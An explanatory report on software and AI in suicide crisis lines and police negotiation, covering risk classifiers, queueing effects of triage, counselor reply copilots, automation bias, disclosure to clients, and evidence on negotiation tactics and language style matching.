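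Trained people often agree about risk, but not always. When three clinical psychologists reviewed 600 Sahar chats without seeing the volunteers' labels, agreement was 0.731 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grimland and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have been better placed to judge the risk in some cases, because they had taken part in the chat while the psychologists had only a transcript.

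Expert labels can give a model a more consistent target to predict. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) had three trained raters apply the Columbia scale to 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Their model sorted sessions into no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts, and anything from considering a method to making an attempt. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 61% for an older type of model. But the researchers duplicated sessions from the smaller groups until all three were equally common in the test set, so it did not reflect the mix of sessions a crisis line receives. They also left out sessions that were very short or ended early.

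People who leave the queue before anyone answers are missing from the training data because no counselor rates them. If they tend to write differently from people who stay, a program trained on that data cannot learn the difference.

A program can also influence the labels it is trained on. Crisis Text Line highlighted flagged conversations in orange and used counselors' reports to retrain its model. A counselor who sees the highlight may ask the texter about suicide in more depth, hear more, and record a higher risk. Another texter with the same thoughts, whose conversation isn't highlighted, might never mention them. The next version would then be trained on records that label the first texter high-risk and the second not. This is a risk of the design, but Crisis Text Line's posts don't establish that it happened.

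### What a flag does to the queue

In the earlier example of 10,000 contacts, 300 of them high-risk, a program with the same 90% specificity but a lower sensitivity of 87% would find 261 high-risk people and miss 39. It would also raise the same 970 false alarms, so it would flag 1,231 people in total and have a positive predictive value of 21%.

Now suppose that one counselor answers everyone, people arrive at random, and the counselor is busy 90% of the time. Flagged people go to the front, but nobody interrupts a conversation that has already begun. Three quantities determine the waits:

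- ρ is the total load, here 0.9.
- ρ₁ is the part of the load that comes from flagged people, here 0.9 × 0.1231, or 0.111.
- W₀ is the average time that a new arrival has to wait for the current conversation to finish.

Under first come, first served, a new arrival waits for the current conversation to end and then for everyone already in the queue. The average number of people in the queue is the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait W, and their conversations will take ρW in total. So W = W₀ + ρW, which gives:

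W = W₀ ÷ (1 − ρ)

With priority, a flagged person waits only for the current conversation and for other flagged people who are already there. By the same reasoning:

W(flagged) = W₀ ÷ (1 − ρ₁)

An unflagged person waits for the current conversation, for everyone already in the queue, and for any flagged people who arrive in the meantime and go ahead. That works out to:

W(unflagged) = W₀ ÷ [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

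Dividing each of these by the old wait cancels W₀. The flagged wait is (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ₁), or 0.1 ÷ 0.889, of what it was, which is a cut of about 89%. The unflagged wait is 1 ÷ 0.889 of what it was, an increase of about 12%. If every conversation lasts 40 minutes, which is close to the average at Sahar, the waits look like this:

| | People | Of whom high-risk | Mean wait in order of arrival | Mean wait with priority |
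|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,231 | 261 | 180 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Not flagged | 8,769 | 39 | 180 minutes | 202 minutes |

The average wait for all 10,000 people is still 180 minutes, but for the 300 high-risk people it falls to about 44 minutes. Of those 300, 261 wait 20 minutes and 39 wait more than three hours, which is longer than they would have waited without the program.

False alarms delay the 39 more than they delay the people the program finds. With no false alarms, flagged people would wait 18 minutes instead of 20, and everyone else would wait 184 minutes instead of 202. A broad definition of risk has a similar effect. If a service flagged a quarter of its texters, flagged people would wait 23 minutes and the rest would wait 232.

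No real crisis line of any size has one counselor and a three-hour queue. With 50 counselors who are each busy 90% of the time, a new arrival rarely has to wait long. If conversations average 40 minutes and vary in length as standard queueing models assume, the average wait in order of arrival is about three minutes. Answering flagged people first cuts their average wait to 20 seconds and adds 22 seconds to everyone else's. The percentage changes are the same as in the one-counselor example, but an extra 22 seconds is a much smaller harm than 22 minutes. The numbers would be different if counselors handled several text conversations at once.

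People who give up waiting matter more, but the formulas assume that everyone stays until a counselor answers and that counselors can keep up on average. Neither assumption holds during a surge. Suppose that 10,000 people write but staff can answer only 8,333, so one in six leaves unanswered. If counselors answer in order of arrival, and high-risk people leave as often as everyone else, about 50 of the 300 high-risk people would leave unanswered. If flagged people were given priority, staff could answer practically all 1,231 of them. The shortage would then fall entirely on the unflagged, 19% of whom would leave. They would include about seven of the 39 high-risk people whom the program missed, so priority would reduce the number of high-risk people left unanswered from about 50 to about seven.

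Triage helps most when a crisis line is overwhelmed and very little when counselors answer within seconds, so a line that tests its triage program during a quiet month may find almost no benefit. The line should also count the people who leave before being answered, because an average waiting time that excludes them can fall when more people give up.

### Predicting attempts from health records

Other programs use diagnoses, prescriptions and other health records to predict suicide attempts months ahead. Their predictions are easier to check than a text classifier's, because health systems can often find out who went on to attempt suicide. But the predictions are harder to act on. Someone has to decide what to do about a patient with a high score, who may not have asked for help, while a person in a crisis line's queue has asked for it and will get a counselor.

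The Veterans Health Administration in the United States uses a program called REACH VET to search health records for the 0.1% of veterans at highest predicted risk and direct them to rapid follow-up. *Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* (2025), a systematic review of randomized trials, notes that outcomes improved in observational studies. Such studies cannot fully separate the effect of follow-up from other differences between the veterans they compare. The group is also so small that, even if its members died by suicide at 30 times the average rate, they would account for only 3% of the suicides.

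Flagging more people raises the base-rate problem again. Kusuma and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of machine-learning models that predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths, almost half of which used health records. Grimland and colleagues report the pooled sensitivity as 66% and the specificity as 87%. If 1% of patients were going to attempt suicide within a year, a model with those figures would be correct for about 5% of the people it flagged.

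The 2025 review, which searched up to May of that year, found only six randomized trials of any kind of AI for suicide prevention, with 793 participants. In three of them, researchers applied machine learning to data from psychotherapy trials to predict outcomes. These three can show how well a model predicts but not whether anyone benefits from the prediction, because none randomly assigned patients to be flagged or not. In one, a model using five variables identified 30.8% of the soldiers who attempted suicide over the next two years. In another, a model predicting whether adolescents would stop harming themselves was right 67% of the time, compared with 63% for clinicians.

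Jaroszewski and colleagues (2022) tested an automated response to flagged posts on the peer-support app Koko. Classifiers picked out posts that signaled acute distress, and the app sent the writer a message about common obstacles to contacting a crisis service. Within hours, use of crisis services was 23% higher among people who got the message than among those who got the usual response. The review rates this evidence as weak, partly because users chose to be on the platform and the follow-up lasted only hours. The trial also did not show that fewer people attempted suicide.

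The value of a flag depends on whether staff follow up and whether the follow-up works. In a hypothetical clinic with 10,000 patients, 100 of whom would attempt suicide in the coming year, a model with the pooled sensitivity and specificity above would flag 1,353 patients, including 66 of the 100. If staff follow up with half of the flagged patients, and follow-up prevents one in five attempts among them, the program prevents about seven attempts. Raising the model's sensitivity to 90% would increase that to nine, while following up with every patient flagged by the original model would increase it to 13. If follow-up has no effect, the program prevents no attempts at any sensitivity, and staff will have spent time on hundreds of patients who would not have attempted suicide anyway.

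## Software that suggests replies to counselors

Once a counselor has picked up a conversation, software can suggest what to write next. Some tools search past conversations for a similar moment and show the counselor's reply. Others use a large language model to draft a new one. A retrieval tool only offers replies that a person once sent, so it cannot make anything up, but an old reply may not fit the current conversation. A language model can tailor its draft to the details of the conversation but may get them wrong. The counselor decides what to send in either case, so the safety of these tools depends heavily on how counselors use them.

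### Finding a similar moment in an old chat

The Dutch national line, 113 Suicide Prevention, has tested a retrieval tool in live chats. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, describe how it works:

1. A counselor who wants help clicks a button, and the tool sends the conversation to a server.
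2. A neural network turns the text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The server compares this vector with 91,252 stored ones, which come from 3,816 earlier chats that the people seeking help had rated positively.
4. The tool shows the replies from the five closest matches, each with the three messages that led up to it.
5. The counselor puts a suggestion into their own words or ignores it. The developers disabled copying and pasting to encourage rephrasing.

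The comparison in step 3 uses cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top half multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom half divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions count. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles and score 0. Developers commonly train such a network on sets of three passages, adjusting it until the two that belong together are closer to each other than to the third.

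Staff at 113 had a say in the choice of retrieval. Salmi asked them to choose between tailored help of unknown origin and a less specific example from a real conversation, and most chose the example, according to *How AI can improve 113 Suicide Prevention's counselling services*, from CWI, the Dutch research institute where he did the work.

The tool worked best on short, common messages, such as a person saying they were reluctant to talk about suicidal thoughts with those close to them. It did worse with long, personal accounts, partly because long messages tend to match other long messages, which take time to read. The positive ratings used to filter the database also apply to whole chats, so it includes weak replies from chats that went well and leaves out good replies from chats that went badly.

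### What the Dutch trial found

Salmi and colleagues randomly assigned counselors to work with or without the tool. They had calculated that they needed 74 participants but ended up with 48. Of the first 40 to sign up, 25 never filled in a questionnaire, so the researchers recruited another 33 at the start of shifts. The 27 counselors with the tool returned 74 questionnaires, and the 21 without it returned 93.

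| | With the tool | Without the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselors' rating of how well they handled difficult situations (1 to 10) | 7.54 | 7.9 | 0.36 |
| Average response time | 43.8 seconds | 47.3 seconds | 0.32 |
| Average length of conversation | 66.2 minutes | 52.2 minutes | Below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, chance could easily explain the first two differences. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

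The last two rows compare conversations in which counselors used the tool with regular ones. Counselors chose when to use it, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways despite the random assignment. Conversations with the tool lasted 14 minutes longer, probably because counselors turned to it in harder conversations, not because it slowed them down.

Later accounts have made the results sound better than they were. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* reports that the tool shortened response times, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). It also says that counselors rated 83% of the suggestions helpful, but two of the researchers made that judgment. CWI says that conversations with the tool were slightly shorter on average, but the original paper reports that they were longer.

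The 83% also covers only 64 of the 180 queries for which the researchers had usable records. They excluded queries made at the very start or end of a conversation, after the counselor had already replied, or while the person was still writing. Of the 64 well-timed queries that remained, 53 returned something usable, compared with 113 (63%) of all 180. Counselors copied a suggestion in 15 of the 53 cases, borrowed parts of one in 21 and wrote something different in 17.

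Salmi and colleagues suggest that the badly timed queries reflect a lack of trust or practice. Some counselors may also have wanted to check a reply they had just sent, a reasonable but unintended use of the tool.

### Drafts written by a language model

An early system called HAILEY suggested edits to people's own replies. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested it with 300 users of the peer-support platform TalkLife. Each participant replied to ten existing posts, and 139 participants could get suggestions for sentences to insert or replace. A classifier scored each reply's empathy from 0 to 6, and the average was 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without it. Other TalkLife users judged the HAILEY replies more empathic in 47% of comparisons and the unaided replies more empathic in 37%. The gain was largest among participants who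 said they found it hard to write supportive replies.

The researchers had removed posts about suicide and self-harm, and they did not measure how the original posters would have felt about the replies. The HAILEY study therefore showed that software can make written support sound more empathic, but it did not show that the software can help people in a crisis.

*CARE* (2026) draws on past chats, as retrieval does, but writes new replies. Its developers gave a language model extra training on successful chats from Sahar, the Israeli crisis service, so that it would write like Sahar's counselors. They compared its suggestions with experts' replies in stored chats. This is a limited test, since two good replies to the same message may have little in common.

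The largest study of AI-drafted replies in live crisis work is *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). It describes a copilot introduced in March 2025 on a WhatsApp helpline that the Vandrevala Foundation runs in India. More than 200 counselors have had access to the copilot, and it has supported over a million of their messages. Counselors can ask for a draft at any point, and it appears in a separate panel.

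Of 56 counselors who used the software and answered a survey, 55 (98.2%) called it helpful or extremely helpful, 80.4% said it improved their efficiency, and 78.6% said it reduced their stress. In interviews, some described it as a second pair of eyes. One had not noticed that a client's husband was absent from the story until a draft reply drew attention to it.

These ratings are probably somewhat too favorable to the copilot. The researchers surveyed only counselors who had used it for at least a month, which leaves out anyone who tried it briefly and gave up. The survey went out in April and May 2025, soon after the launch, and the helpline's leadership helped recruit participants. The researchers did not measure client outcomes, so the study cannot show whether people in crisis were better off.

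Pham and colleagues mention earlier work at the same helpline in which the copilot improved counseling quality on 23 metrics. They cite no study and name none of the metrics, so the claim adds little to the evidence.

### What counselors changed

The edits show more about the drafts than the survey does. Over seven months, 108 counselors sent 94,209 messages while using the copilot, and 27,778 of these were substantially edited drafts. In the other 70.5%, which Pham and colleagues excluded, the counselor either rejected the draft or sent a message almost identical to it. Without separate figures for these two cases, readers cannot calculate how often counselors sent a draft with little or no change.

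A language model sorted the edits into types, and the researchers checked a sample of its work. One message could involve several types:

| Type of edit | Share of edited messages |
|---|---|
| Removed a question | 55.0% |
| Removed an expression of empathy | 33.5% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% |
| Added an expression of empathy | 7.5% |

Counselors removed empathy from the drafts more than four times as often as they added it. Yet help with empathetic wording was the benefit they most often volunteered in the survey. This is probably because the drafts contained plenty of sympathetic phrases and counselors kept the ones they wanted. A program that always adds empathy, as HAILEY was designed to do, would not meet the needs of many of these counselors.

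Some counselors removed early questions to build rapport and let the client lead. Others complained that the copilot moved to coping techniques too soon. Cutting a question can therefore improve a reply, but that depends heavily on the question. The analysis does not separate questions about suicide or immediate safety from questions about, for example, a client's job. A helpline that requires counselors to ask about suicide would need to know whether they were deleting those questions.

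### Suicidal conversations

Counselors disagreed most about how much the copilot helped in cases of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Of the 56 counselors in the survey, 11 said it helped most in these cases, and eight said it helped least in them.

Experience seems to explain part of the split. Nine of the 20 counselors with less than six months' experience agreed that the copilot helped them keep clients physically safe, compared with 29 of the 36 with more experience. One newcomer, who handled one client at a time, told interviewers that in high-risk cases it was better to write the reply unaided than to wait for the copilot. A counselor with more than three years' experience, who often had three clients at once, valued its suggestions for extra safety checks.

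That counts against the hope that a copilot will make up for inexperience. A copilot may be most useful to counselors who already know which safety checks to make and can tell when a draft omits one. However, the groups are small, and the answers are counselors' opinions, not measures of client safety. Several counselors also wrote that editing drafts caused delays, or that the copilot was poor at detecting suicidal thoughts.

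### Tools that leave the writing to the counselor

Some tools analyze the conversation but do not write the reply. In *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) tested a German system for email counseling that summarizes the exchange, lists the client's goals and circumstances, and maps the people in the client's life. It also suggests methods the counselor could try next and hypotheses about what is going on. Many of its summary points link to the supporting passage in the client's email, so a counselor can check them quickly.

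For four weeks, 34 professional counselors used CAIA while emailing 13 trained students who played clients. They exchanged 321 messages in 36 threads. The counselors opened the suggested methods most often (190 times), followed by the hypotheses (178 times). They also moved back and forth between the hypotheses and the summary of the client's situation more often than expected by chance, which suggests that some were checking the software's interpretation against the facts.

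The researchers asked the counselors to explore the tools, so how often they opened each one partly reflects curiosity. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the counseling improved. A counselor in a crisis chat also lacks the time that email allows for reading several panels of analysis.

Summaries may be the most useful feature for a crisis line. At 113, counselors often queried the retrieval tool just after taking over a chat from the triage team, and Salmi and colleagues suspect that these counselors needed a summary. Pham and colleagues interviewed 20 counselors, and half asked for one. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes a pilot of four types of case summary, in which human raters preferred the longer, more structured ones. But if a summary leaves out a past suicide attempt, a counselor who relies on the summary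 may never scroll up and learn of the attempt.

Software could also comment on what the counselor has written. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* proposes this for a suicide prevention chat line. Before sending a message, the counselor would see, for example, that a closed question could become an open one. The counselor still has to think of a reply, which isn't necessary when the software writes a complete draft.

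### How much time a copilot could save

Unlike triage, saving time increases the number of people a line can help. When a line is close to its limit, shortening conversations by 10% can also more than halve the wait. In the earlier example, one counselor was busy 90% of the time, conversations lasted 40 minutes and the average wait was 180 minutes. If a copilot cut each conversation to 36 minutes, the counselor would be busy 81% of the time and the average wait would fall to about 77 minutes.

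No study here shows that a copilot saves that much, or that it shortens conversations. The Dutch trial found no significant difference in response time, and the Indian figures on efficiency are counselors' own impressions. Counselors spend much of a text conversation waiting for the other person to write, and faster drafts do not shorten that wait.

A crisis line could also use the time saved to have each counselor handle more conversations at once. Some counselors in India said the copilot helped them do this, but some found its drafts less accurate when they had several cases open. Handling more conversations would also leave counselors less time to check each draft.

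### Approving drafts out of habit

A counselor's review protects clients only if the counselor reads the draft and is willing to change it. People often trust automated output too much, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. Both conditions apply to a busy counselor who finds the copilot helpful.

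The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that people relied more on automation when rushed in some earlier experiments and less in others. It also cites research in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis after software disagreed with them. New counselors may be similarly easy to sway, though nobody appears to have tested this on a crisis line.

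Even a low error rate would matter at this scale. If one draft in 200 contained a serious mistake, 94,209 drafts would contain about 470. Counselors would send about 47 of these if they caught 90%, and about 235 if they caught half. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but counselors who rarely saw one might stop looking for them.

The Indian study doesn't report how many serious mistakes the drafts contained or how many of those mistakes counselors caught. A high rate of editing would not show that counselors were catching them, since a counselor can improve the tone of a message and leave a dangerous suggestion in it.

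The format of the suggestions could affect how closely counselors consider them. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) describes a tool that offers three short suggestions after each message, which the supporter can adopt, adapt or ignore. Choosing among three requires at least some comparison, whereas a counselor can accept a single complete draft with a click. Disabling copy and paste, as 113 did, also forces the counselor to engage with the words, though it makes replying somewhat slower.

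### Losing practice

In the survey, 69.6% of counselors said the copilot had improved their skills, but in the interviews, 11 of 20 worried that it would erode them. Both could be right, because counselors can pick up good phrases from the drafts while getting less practice at finding their own words.

Some counselors would notice the loss when they moved from text to phone calls, where no draft appears on the screen. One counselor interviewed worried about this, and another had avoided the copilot altogether to learn the work first. The copilot also sometimes loaded slowly or returned a blank reply, which left counselors to manage without it in the middle of a conversation.

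No direct evidence yet shows that crisis line counselors lose skill by using suggested replies. Pham and colleagues point to research linking routine AI assistance to a decline in clinicians' unassisted skill, but they did not test their own counselors without the copilot. A convincing study would compare counselors' unaided replies before and after months of using a copilot with those of colleagues who never had one. New counselors could learn to work without drafts first, perhaps by practicing with simulated clients and getting feedback. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), novices who practiced and got feedback showed more empathy than those who only practiced.

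### Telling the client

People who contact a crisis line may assume that the person who answers chooses the words. In *PeerPen* (2026), 15 peer supporters tried an AI writing assistant for online mental health communities. The assistant made writing less burdensome, but they worried about authenticity, authorship and trust. They felt that the value of a supportive reply depended partly on how someone came to write it.

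Some clients suspect they are talking to a machine even when no AI is involved. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,777 conversations at the same Indian helpline, all handled by counselors without AI assistance. A language model found 1,157 (1.5%) in which the client suspected AI. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Suspicion was associated with unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies, and long delays. Some clients may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many conversations.

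Of those 1,157 clients, 250 (21.5%) said explicitly that they wanted a human and two said they preferred AI. Most of the rest expressed no clear preference. The 21.5% covers only people who were already suspicious, so it does not measure how many of the helpline's clients would object to a copilot.

In 975 of the conversations the counselor reassured the client, and 534 of those clients (54.8%) became less suspicious, while another 269 moved on. In the other 182 the counselor steered back to the client's problem without answering directly, and just over half of those clients kept pressing, became frustrated or left. A direct answer looks like the better choice, but counselors were not randomly assigned to either approach, and the more hostile clients may have been harder to reassure.

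When a client asks whether they are talking to an AI, a counselor who has just sent a copilot's draft can truthfully claim to be human, but the client may take that to mean that a human wrote the message. Fourteen of the 20 counselors interviewed about the copilot used it less after clients asked them this question, which suggests that many of them felt this difficulty.

The main argument against disclosure is that it could put people off. Shah and colleagues cite research in which people rated messages less favorably when they suspected AI involvement, whether or not they were right. Someone at imminent risk who reads a notice about AI might leave before a counselor can help. But secrecy is also risky, because people who find out later may stop trusting the line, as Koko's undisclosed use of AI drafts had already shown.

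On balance, the case for disclosure is stronger. Evidence that AI involvement changes how people receive a message is also evidence that they care about it. A crisis line could state plainly in one sentence of its automated greeting that a person will read and answer every message and may use software to help with the wording. Counselors could say the same when asked. If a client objects, the counselor can stop using the copilot for the rest of that conversation.

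## Hostage negotiation: what works and what software adds

Software that drafts replies for a crisis line may not be easy to adapt for police negotiators, even though they use many of the same listening skills as crisis counselors. The person a negotiator is talking to may be threatening someone else, and research on police negotiation relies on fewer cases and weaker comparisons than research on crisis lines.

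### Most callouts involve no hostage

Strictly speaking, a hostage-taker holds someone to force a third party, usually the police, to meet a demand. The demand gives the police something to bargain over. Many incidents that look similar involve no such demand. A man who stops his partner from leaving the house during a fight may want nothing from the police except that they go away. Researchers call an incident instrumental if the person is pursuing a practical goal and expressive if emotion is driving it.

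Expressive incidents are far more common. *Different Mindset* (Roush, 2002) reports that only 12% of about 3,000 incidents in the FBI's records were hostage situations. Grubb, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *From “Sad People on Bridges” To “Kidnap and Extortion”*, interviewed 15 negotiators from nine English police forces. Many had never handled a true hostage incident, and two had handled one each, in five and ten years of service respectively. They mostly dealt with people who were suicidal, missing and at high risk, or barricaded at home.

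The researchers chose these negotiators for the variety of their experience, so the interviews show the range of the work better than how often each kind of incident occurs. But police records show a similar pattern. Negotiators in the English counties of Norfolk and Suffolk logged 166 deployments in 2015 and 2016, and only 11 involved a hostage or anyone else held against their will. In a survey of 501 American negotiators, reported in Police Chief Magazine's *Police Hostage (Crisis) Negotiators in the US*, the most common callouts were to barricaded people.

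The type of incident affects which tactics work. Grubb (2021), in *Understanding the Communication Dynamics Inherent to Police Hostage and Crisis Negotiation*, cites research in which appeals to legitimacy were associated with success in expressive cases and with failure in instrumental ones. A program that suggests tactics would therefore need to account for the type of incident, which can change during the negotiation.

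Checklists can also mislead. The FBI lists conditions that an incident should meet before police treat it as negotiable. Dolnik (2003) points out that most kidnappings fail at least half of them, yet negotiators have resolved most kidnappings successfully. Software that applied the list literally would often advise against negotiations that would have succeeded.

### The Behavioral Change Stairway

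The FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit developed the Behavioral Change Stairway, the best-known model of how a negotiator persuades someone. *Crisis (hostage) Negotiation* (Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano, 2005) reviews the model, which has five stages, each building on the ones before.

In an invented case, Daniel has lost his job, locked himself in his apartment and told his sister he wants to die. Ruth, a police negotiator, is talking to him through the door.

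1. Active listening: Ruth gets Daniel to talk and shows that she is following. When he says that his boss cleared his desk before telling him, she repeats his last words as a question, "Before telling you?", and waits. Later she names the emotion she hears: "You sound humiliated."
2. Empathy: Ruth works out how things look to Daniel and lets him know that she understands. "Eleven years there," she says, "and nobody sat down with you." Daniel says, "Exactly."
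3. Rapport: The conversation becomes easier. Daniel stops shouting, uses Ruth's name and asks whether she has ever been fired.
4. Influence: Daniel is now willing to consider a suggestion, so Ruth bases one on something he has told her: "You said your sister will be up all night worrying. Would you come out and call her with me?"
5. Behavior change: Daniel asks what will happen when he opens the door. Ruth describes each step, and he comes out.

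In a later version from 2009, the negotiator uses active listening throughout. A 2019 version, designed for suicidal people, adds trust as a stage between rapport and influence.

Some negotiators doubt that the stages must come in order. *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models*, an article from the British security research center CREST, describes a survey of 84 negotiators from 14 countries. Of those surveyed, 78% said they had sometimes changed a person's behavior early, without completing the stages.

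Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands then tested the order in an experiment. They asked 94 people to imagine being suicidal and sent them scripted text messages from a negotiator. When the negotiator built empathy, rapport and trust before asking the person to move somewhere safer, 55% agreed, compared with 32% when the request came first. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 4 to 43 percentage points.

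Following the stages in order probably helps, but the 2019 version's claim that behavior changes only after every earlier stage looks too strong. Asking early did not seem to damage the relationship. However, the participants were imagining a crisis and risked nothing by agreeing.

Recordings of real negotiations have cast doubt on another common piece of advice, never to challenge a suicidal person. Sikveland, Kevoe-Feldman and Stokoe (2019), whose work Grubb reviews, used conversation analysis, which follows talk turn by turn to see how each remark affects the next. They found that negotiators could overcome resistance by challenging a person's reasoning, provided the challenge drew on what the person had already said. If Daniel said that nobody would miss him, Ruth could remind him that he expected his sister to be awake all night. People easily dismissed challenges that lacked this basis.

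Conversation analysis has the advantage of using what people said in real emergencies. It can show that a person softened right after a particular remark, but not whether they would have softened without it.

### What incident records can predict

The FBI also collects incident reports in its Hostage and Barricade Database System (HOBAS). In *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents*, Neller and Healy (2021) used 7,216 of these reports, covering 35 years, to build two scoring tools. One predicts whether an incident will end in negotiation or surrender, and the other predicts whether violence will occur after the incident has begun. They chose and weighted the predictors using some of the incidents and tested the tools on others. They judged the accuracy acceptable throughout.

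Like crisis-line classifiers, a tool that predicts violence can have acceptable accuracy and still raise many false alarms. If 10% of incidents turn violent, only 31% of the warnings from a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would be correct. Such a warning might justify moving bystanders further back, but not sending in a tactical team.

Police also cannot work out what to do from a prediction. *Predictors of Successful Resolutions and Avoidance of Harms in Crisis Negotiations* (Pace, Benning and colleagues, 2025) analyzed HOBAS records from 1982 to 2023. Negotiated endings were more likely when a trained negotiator started the conversation and less likely when police used a bullhorn. Violence was more likely when the incident commander routinely trained with a SWAT (tactical) team.

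Training negotiators may well help, which is the explanation Pace and colleagues favor. But police may resort to a bullhorn because the person won't pick up the phone, and commanders in places with more violent incidents may train with SWAT more often. Police agencies also choose whether to report an incident to HOBAS. If they are more eager to report successes than failures, the database will make negotiation look more effective than it is.

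### Do matching words signal success?

People who get along often start to talk alike. Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010), in *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, set out a formula for measuring this that researchers now commonly use. It covers nine kinds of function word, such as pronouns, articles and negations, which people use constantly whatever the topic. For each kind, let a and b be the percentages of the two speakers' words that belong to it:

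matching = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b)

If pronouns make up 10% of a negotiator's words and 14% of a hostage-taker's, the difference is 4 and the sum is 24. The pronoun score is 1 − 4 ÷ 24, or 0.83. Averaging the scores for all nine kinds of word gives an overall score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

The formula works poorly on short messages. If two 20-word messages each contain two pronouns, their pronoun score is 1, but replacing one other word in either message with a pronoun lowers the score to 0.80. A live display would have to average scores over a long stretch of talk to stay steady, so it would be slow to show a sudden change.

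Gonzales and colleagues tested their measure on groups of students looking up facts in almanacs. The best-known evidence from hostage negotiations is older and uses a different calculation. Taylor and Thomas's *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome* (2008) analyzed transcripts of nine American negotiations, four of which ended peacefully. A program counted how often each side used 18 kinds of word, and the researchers correlated the two sides' counts. A correlation of 1 means the counts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

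Over longer stretches, the average correlation in style was 0.46 in the successful negotiations and 0.05 in the others, but from one turn to the next the averages were almost identical (0.05 and 0.04).

In the successful negotiations, the two sides also matched each other's positive emotion and focus on the present, while in the failures they matched each other's negations and focus on the past. A program that simply told a negotiator to match more could therefore encourage more hostility on both sides. The advice would also be hard to follow, because people choose function words largely without thinking.

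The difference between 0.46 and 0.05 is less certain than it looks. Taylor and Thomas's significance test compared 18 word categories between successful and failed negotiations and treated each category as independent evidence, although all 18 came from the same nine negotiations. One unusually cooperative or incoherent hostage-taker could affect many categories at once.

According to Grubb, a later study (Rogan, 2011) found a different pattern, with more matching in incidents that ended in suicide than in those that ended in surrender. In both studies, unstable matching was associated with bad endings, which is probably a better lead for future research than the overall level of matching. But Taylor and Thomas had not predicted this association, and four peaceful endings are too few to set a threshold for an alarm.

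### Why a peaceful ending does not show what worked

Even a strong correlation would not show that matching causes peaceful endings. A hostage-taker who has already decided to give up may talk more calmly and be easier to match. Someone who is very drunk may be hard to match and more likely to do something dangerous. Rogan suggests that negotiators may have tried harder to connect with the people they thought most likely to die, which would explain why he found more matching in the suicides.

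Experiments can separate these explanations by changing how people talk and observing the results. Muir and colleagues did this in an online negotiation exercise by telling some pairs to mimic each other's words. *The Cooperation Link* (2018) describes three experiments in which the association between mimicry and success depended on the setting and on whether the two sides had equal power. Such exercises can show that mimicry sometimes helps people bargain, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would affect an armed person who has not slept for a day.

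The choice of cases is also a problem, because Taylor and Thomas used the transcripts they could get, all from long negotiations. If someone surrenders in ten minutes, there may be no recording worth transcribing. The nine incidents also mixed criminal, domestic and political cases, which may differ in how people talk and how they end.

Most of this research also lacks a control group, which matters because some people give up without negotiation. In Norfolk and Suffolk, 51% of the 166 deployments ended through negotiation, but another 28% ended in a surrender that the police did not negotiate. A negotiator who had been talking before one of those surrenders might easily have taken credit for it.

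Police forces could test a software aid by staggering its introduction in random order, as the ASIST trial did with training on crisis lines. The trial would need many incidents, because injuries and suicides are rare. Among the 151 Norfolk and Suffolk deployments with a recorded outcome, the records list one injury to the person in crisis and one suicide. If 2% of incidents ended in injury or suicide, a trial would need about 4,600 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. The two forces had 103 deployments in 2016, so they would take about 45 years to reach that number. A realistic trial would have to be national or measure something more common, such as how long incidents last or how often a tactical team goes in.

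### Software for live negotiations

Taylor and Thomas suggested in 2008 that automated transcription could one day feed a matching score into a tool for live decisions. Transcription is much better now, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no published study of whether AI advice during a live police negotiation improves the outcome. Some forces may use general-purpose chatbots for notes without announcing it.

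The police uses of AI reported in the autumn of 2026 are for work related to hostage negotiation. WBAP's *Fort Worth Police Turn To AI For Real-Time De-Escalation Training* (2026) describes a system, used only in training, that simulates tense encounters and scores officers' words. In Boulder, Colorado, an AI agent is to answer the police non-emergency line so that dispatchers have more time for urgent calls, according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

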